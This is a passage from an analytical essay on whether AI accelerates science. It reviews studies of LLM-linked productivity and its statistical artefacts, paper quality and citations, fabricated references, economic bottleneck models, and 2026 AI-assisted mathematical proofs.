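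The later months cause no trouble, because nothing restricts what an author does in them. The problem is the month before adoption, which serves as the baseline. It can't contain a flagged paper, since the author would then have counted as an adopter already. Months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition, so the baseline is unusually quiet. Renault and colleagues worked through the case in which monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, with an average of μ papers. Output in the baseline month then averages only μ(1 − p), while later months return to μ. On the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses, the spurious gain is

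log(μ / (μ(1 − p))) = −log(1 − p)

With p at 0.3 this is 0.36, so an author whose habits never changed appears to write 43% more.

Renault and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors on whom LLMs had no effect. When they dated adoption by each author's first flag, they found a statistically significant gain in 99.8% of simulations. When they assigned the dates at random, they found one in 4.9%, about what chance would produce. They then repeated the arXiv analysis on real papers, first with an LLM detector and then with flags that carry no information about LLM use.

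| Rule for flagging a paper | Average gain after the first flag (log scale) |
|---|---|
| LLM detector | 0.36 |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| Random, 10% of papers | 0.16 |
| Random, 20% of papers | 0.31 |
| Random, 30% of papers | 0.44 |
| LLM detector, applied to 2020–2022 | 0.11 |

Authors who used the word "data" thus seemed to gain about as much productivity as authors who used an LLM. The journal *PNAS* has since published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre.

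The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the mechanism exists but dispute its size. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers, and at that rate the formula gives a spurious gain of 17%, not 43%. They also compared the detector with random flagging at the same rate, and the gain with the detector was 0.119 higher on the log scale, or about 13%.

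They also tried four designs that avoid the problem of the quiet month. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, or by 25% with a stricter definition of LLM use, though other changes between those years could have contributed. In another, they added future adopters to the comparison group, which gives that group a quiet baseline month too. This reduced the estimated gain to about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound because some authors in the comparison group later used LLMs. They found no gain in data from before ChatGPT with any of the four designs.

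After this reply, it is hard to argue that the whole association is an artefact, but the original figure of 36% now looks too high. The excess of 0.119 is only a third of the 0.36 that Renault and colleagues found with their detector. Kusumegi and colleagues call the artefact small relative to the association, which fits their numbers only if random flags greatly exaggerate the artefact. They argue that random flags do exaggerate it, because prolific authors collect more flags of every kind, but they don't say by how much.

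Neither side claims to have measured the causal effect of LLMs. Scientists may start using an LLM because they already have several papers to finish. The data also end in June 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of a research project, so the effect today could be much larger.

### Polished prose and what authors cite

An increase in the number of papers doesn't necessarily lower their quality. To study quality, Kusumegi and colleagues examined readers' long-standing assumption that accomplished writing reflects careful science. They scored the complexity of each preprint's abstract by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with higher odds of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with lower odds among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions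 to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. The reversal does show that reviewers can no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of quality. It is less clear evidence of weak research, because reviewers who recognise and dislike machine-written prose would also mark it down. It also compares LLM-assisted papers only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they are worse on average than other papers.

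Reports from journals and readers are more negative. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT launched, while the writing has got worse. In the comments under Woit's post, the physicist Kevin Zhou wrote that obviously AI-generated papers in his small corner of particle physics went from one a month to one a week during 2025. He had noticed no rise in overall volume but a sharp fall in interesting papers, and he now meets senior colleagues who have stopped reading arXiv. One physicist's impression proves little, but he describes the kind of damage that Kapoor and Narayanan expect from overproduction.

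They also expect AI to concentrate attention further on famous work, deepening the pattern that Chu and Evans found in large fields, but the evidence goes against this. After adopting LLMs, authors cited works that were on average 0.38 years younger and had 2.3% fewer citations, and they were 12% more likely to cite books. The difference in citations is small, and part of it may be because newer works have had less time to be cited.

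Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar shift in what people read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot powered by GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. After that, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often and chose papers about two months newer, compared with those who came through Google. This comparison doesn't require guessing who used an LLM to write, but the chatbot may have attracted new kinds of people to Bing.

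### Machine learning and the range of topics

A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI as a research method, and identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

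Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. But AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled batches of papers, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. The distance was 4.6% shorter for AI papers than for non-AI papers.

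Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work was an AI paper. Such citations suggest that researchers are building on each other's results. The team describes the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. They found that AI use was concentrated where data were abundant, and they worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

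Most of these findings concern older kinds of AI. Scientists most often used statistical techniques from before the deep learning boom, followed by neural networks for tasks such as classifying images, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the LLM years preliminary. As the political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, they looked for explicit uses of AI, such as data analysis, and did not try to detect papers written with an LLM. So their findings don't contradict those of Kusumegi and colleagues, since a biologist can use machine learning on a popular topic and a chatbot to find obscure references for the same paper. Farrell predicts that LLMs will narrow science further because they excel at reproducing established templates.

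The findings about careers are associations, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to take up AI and would have published more even without it. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers. That comparison removes some of these differences, but not any that arose later. There may also be a counting effect like the one Renault and colleagues found. If one AI paper is enough to count someone as an AI user, scientists who write more papers are more likely to be counted.

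The narrowing may have other explanations too. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but they compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science before and after AI. A small group of narrow papers would not make the whole literature narrower unless AI drew researchers away from other subjects. Papers that use AI may also appear more alike partly because their abstracts share the vocabulary of the method.

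A useful tool could produce lonely crowds too, since scientists in unrelated fields would cite it and have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing an AI paper range slightly more widely than those citing other work, which fits this explanation.

### References to papers that don't exist

Kapoor and Narayanan suspected in 2025 that generative AI would bring widespread errors of its own. One easily counted kind is the invented reference, which LLMs sometimes produce with a plausible title and the names of real researchers. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues scanned 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for such references and reported the results in *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026).

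The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were becoming common, but the audit could not establish the cause. Topaz and colleagues also raised paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, according to Practical Neurology.

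The true rate may be higher, because the team checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical database, but more than 99% of the papers from early 2026 passed the check. An invented reference does not make a paper's findings wrong. The main worry is that if neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up a reference, which is easy to do, they may not have checked harder things, such as the code.

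### Evidence closer to progress

Submission counts and output per author measure production. Reviewers' scores, odds of publication and invented references are indirect signs of quality, but neither set measures progress.

Time saved would not measure scientific progress. If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, testing and checking become the bottleneck, as in Kapoor and Narayanan's toll booth analogy. Untested hypotheses would then pile up even if scientists tested more of them each year. Science would speed up less than one would expect from the hours saved, but it would not necessarily slow down.

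A study of AlphaFold comes closer to measuring progress, because it follows where research went after a single AI advance. In July 2021 biologists gained access, almost overnight, to hundreds of thousands of protein structures AlphaFold had predicted. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures were not. Basic research on the previously unknown structures' proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the rest. Here AI moved scientists towards neglected subjects, the reverse of what Hao and colleagues fear, probably because it supplied data where there had been none.

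Because the protein structures became available suddenly, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between scientists who chose to use AI and those who didn't. But it measures research activity rather than discoveries. Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that early-stage drug developers are turning to the newly mapped proteins.

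## Formal models, AI discoveries and the case for acceleration

A commenter on an EA Forum repost of the essay objected that publication records can only cover AI that scientists have already used, while the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to answer concern much stronger systems. If the objection holds, the essay could be right about the language models of July 2025 and still not answer the industry leaders' forecasts.

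Later events have strengthened the objection. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) draws the general lesson from surprises like this that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model on that date, and gives little evidence about later ones.

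Still, some of the problems the essay describes would get worse as AI improves. Better AI should make fewer coding errors and catch more of other people's, but it would also make papers even easier to produce and give scientists less reason to work problems out for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scientists adopt new tools much faster than they develop quality control, whereas companies that care about their reputation have to slow down after a shoddy AI product fails.

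Narayanan also doubts that AI can improve so quickly everywhere. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss his view that the pace depends on the outside world. Makers of self-driving cars can learn from real failures only after they happen, and the public may not want to be test subjects. A computer, however, can check a mathematical proof without real-world trials, which may be why progress has come first in mathematics.

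### How far bottlenecks limit the gain

Dario Amodei's forecast amounts to roughly a tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine once powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought such AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. He also allowed for limits other than intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) opens with a passage in which Amodei asks what other things "become limiting factors when intelligence is very high".

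Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turned that question into a model. Research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a share γ. A second number, θ, is always negative and sets how badly a slow task holds up the rest. The laboratory has a fixed budget, which it can move between tasks. If AI becomes so good and cheap that its share of the tasks costs almost nothing, Jones's formula implies that progress is faster than with humans doing everything by a factor of

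1 / (1 − γ)^(1 + 1/|θ|)

In the strictest case, where θ is very negative, the slowest task sets the pace and the exponent is 1. If AI takes over half the tasks, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, and progress doubles. After that, smarter AI adds nothing unless it takes over more tasks. A tenfold speed-up like Amodei's requires AI to do 90% of the tasks. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1), the exponent is 2 and 68% would be enough.

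Even this may be too optimistic about medicine, because in the model, money can speed up any task. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however many people run it, though a richer laboratory can run more trials at once.

Jones also calculates that if machines account for a fifth of research spending, making them 1% better at their tasks raises the rate of progress by about 0.2%. As machines improve, their share of spending shrinks, and so does the gain from the next improvement.

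None of this predicts that AI will slow science, since the factor above never falls below 1. In a bottleneck model, widening the highway in front of a toll booth is wasteful but harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is "sure to make things worse", but that holds only if extra production also does some damage.

### What researchers do with the time they save

In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted effects that would arise even if LLMs saved time, cost almost nothing and introduced no extra errors. Their mathematics comes from foraging theory, in which ecologists ask how long an animal should feed in one patch before moving to the next.

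In their model, a researcher first spends a discovery time s finding out how valuable a project is. If its value v is too low, the researcher drops it and starts another. Otherwise the researcher does the work a required to produce a paper, such as making figures and submitting the manuscript, then spends a discretionary time b on improvements, such as follow-up experiments. Thoroughness is the share of the project's potential value that the researcher realises, and each extra hour of b adds less to it than the one before.

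An hour spent improving one paper is an hour not spent on the next. What that hour could earn elsewhere is the opportunity cost of the researcher's time, and for someone who plans well it equals the long-run average:

λ = average value per project / average time per project

The researcher keeps improving a paper until another hour would add less than λ, then moves on.

Speeding up any stage raises λ, but the effects on project selection and thoroughness depend on the stage. If AI shortens discovery, researchers become choosier, because starting again takes less time, and less thorough with the projects they keep. If AI shortens the required work, they publish a larger share of their projects but develop each one less thoroughly. If AI speeds up the discretionary work, however, papers become more thorough, because the gain from each hour of improvement grows by more than the value of spending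 that hour on other projects. Duede and colleagues stress the first two results and conclude that LLMs push scientists "to do more, less well".

A simplified example shows roughly how large the effects are. Suppose every project is worth 1, thoroughness is 1 − e^(−b), and discovery and required work together take 4 units of time without AI. The table gives the researcher's best plan when AI makes some of the work four times as fast.

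| Work that AI speeds up | Thoroughness | Papers per unit of time | Scientific value per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | baseline | baseline |
| Discovery and required work | 68% | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Discretionary work | 95% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times |
| All of it | 86% | 4 times | 4 times |

When AI speeds up only discovery and required work, the gap between production and progress widens. Each paper is worth a fifth less, but science moves more than twice as fast, so progress is slow only relative to the growth in papers. When AI speeds up only discretionary work, the gap narrows. The "more, less well" prediction therefore depends on whether AI helps more with required work than with discretionary work such as follow-up analyses. That was a reasonable assumption when chatbots mainly polished prose, but it is less safe now that agents can run the analyses.

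Because λ is the value produced per unit of time, flawless AI speeds up science in every version of the model, provided that researchers earn rewards in proportion to scientific value. In practice, they also earn rewards just for publishing. If each paper in the same example also brings its author a flat bonus of 1, as much as the best possible work on it would, a researcher without AI still develops papers to 67%. Once AI cuts discovery and required work from 4 to 1, the researcher does best by skipping the discretionary work altogether. Five times as many papers appear, and their scientific value drops to zero. The model exaggerates this drop by treating a bare-minimum paper as worthless, but it shows how AI that makes no mistakes could still cause an absolute slowdown in science.

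Carl Bergstrom, one of the model's four authors, also blames the incentives. He told ScienceNet (2026), a Chinese science news site, that LLMs mostly expose a problem science already had and are seldom the problem themselves. He would judge candidates for tenure on their five best papers. The economist Joshua Gans is less worried. He says in the same report that researchers can still choose to refine a project, and that less polish may be worth accepting for more scientific output. He is right in the table's second row, where total value more than doubles, but would be wrong with the flat bonus. James Evans, who edits two journals, describes something closer to the bonus case, with a roughly ninefold rise in submissions, more than 90% of them AI-generated junk.

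The model also counts the time it takes to write a paper but not the time others spend reading it. It therefore leaves out the possibility that good papers go unnoticed when too many are published, which Chu and Evans think happens in large fields. Including reading time would reduce the gains in the table, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

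Mathematics now has real AI discoveries to compare with the formal models. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers to distrust headlines about such discoveries, because the results might not hold up or AI might have been only one of many tools used. In 2026, the first reason no longer applies to mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The position of these points governs how often prime numbers occur. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude tried more than 600 initial ideas and proved that over 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. In September, about ten thousand agents at OpenAI worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.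 They proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. OpenAI released several hundred further results in October, and Alpöge's full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

People contributed to some of this. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method for making fluids break down under a rougher force, and two other mathematicians had been extending it to smooth forces with AI's help. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and steered it towards a promising approach, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

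His proof was released without a paper and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and that it was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

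Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and such a proof establishes those consequences. That is a real gain, although most mathematicians had already assumed the hypothesis was true. In an interview that Williams quotes, Tao also valued the problem because a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the 17 million lines contain one, other mathematicians can't use it until somebody finds it.

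### Whether anyone will do the digging

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that people may not bother, citing as evidence a story told by William Thurston. Early in his career, Thurston proved the most important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Mathematicians then began advising one another to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought that interesting questions remained and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed.

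The essay gives two reasons why mathematicians left the field. Thurston's write-ups were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, so few had a reason to learn a subject whose best theorems had already been proved. Both reasons apply more strongly to a proof that exists only as code. If many fields lost researchers this way, correct results would have caused an absolute slowdown in progress. However, this is one man's recollection of one field, and it differs from the case of a code-only proof because Thurston understood his own theorems.

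On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration along the same lines. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements but don't think aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. They point out that anyone with access to the models can do this, so it will happen whether or not mathematicians approve.

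There is little sign so far that researchers are abandoning the problems AI has solved. Someone has already reached the August bound on the zeta function by a different method, and two papers have examined what the Navier–Stokes construction depends on. The mathematician Jack Thorne's talk on the Riemann proof at Cambridge packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge expects others to shorten the argument enormously and intends to write it up properly himself. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI could also help by explaining proofs to people.

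But the most famous problem in mathematics would have attracted many people anyway. A better test will be whether students still choose the less famous subjects of OpenAI's October results, and it is too early to know.

In medicine or engineering, people mainly want results, as the essay grants for applied work. A drug that works helps patients before anyone can explain why, though understanding it helps to predict when it will fail. But no program can check a drug as Lean checks a proof. Laboratories and hospitals have to test it, so the bottlenecks that Amodei asked about apply again. The 2026 proofs show that AI can make major discoveries, but they are therefore weaker evidence that it can make them quickly in biology. Williams also suggests that the ability behind the proofs may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

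Gusev and Bernal Neira ran the closest thing to a test outside pure mathematics. They gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a research area and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make correct and useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents wrote draft papers, research notes and formal proofs covering five areas of the physical sciences and optimization.

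Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They estimate that checking everything would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of it is new. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. In a sixth area the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which have not yet been run.
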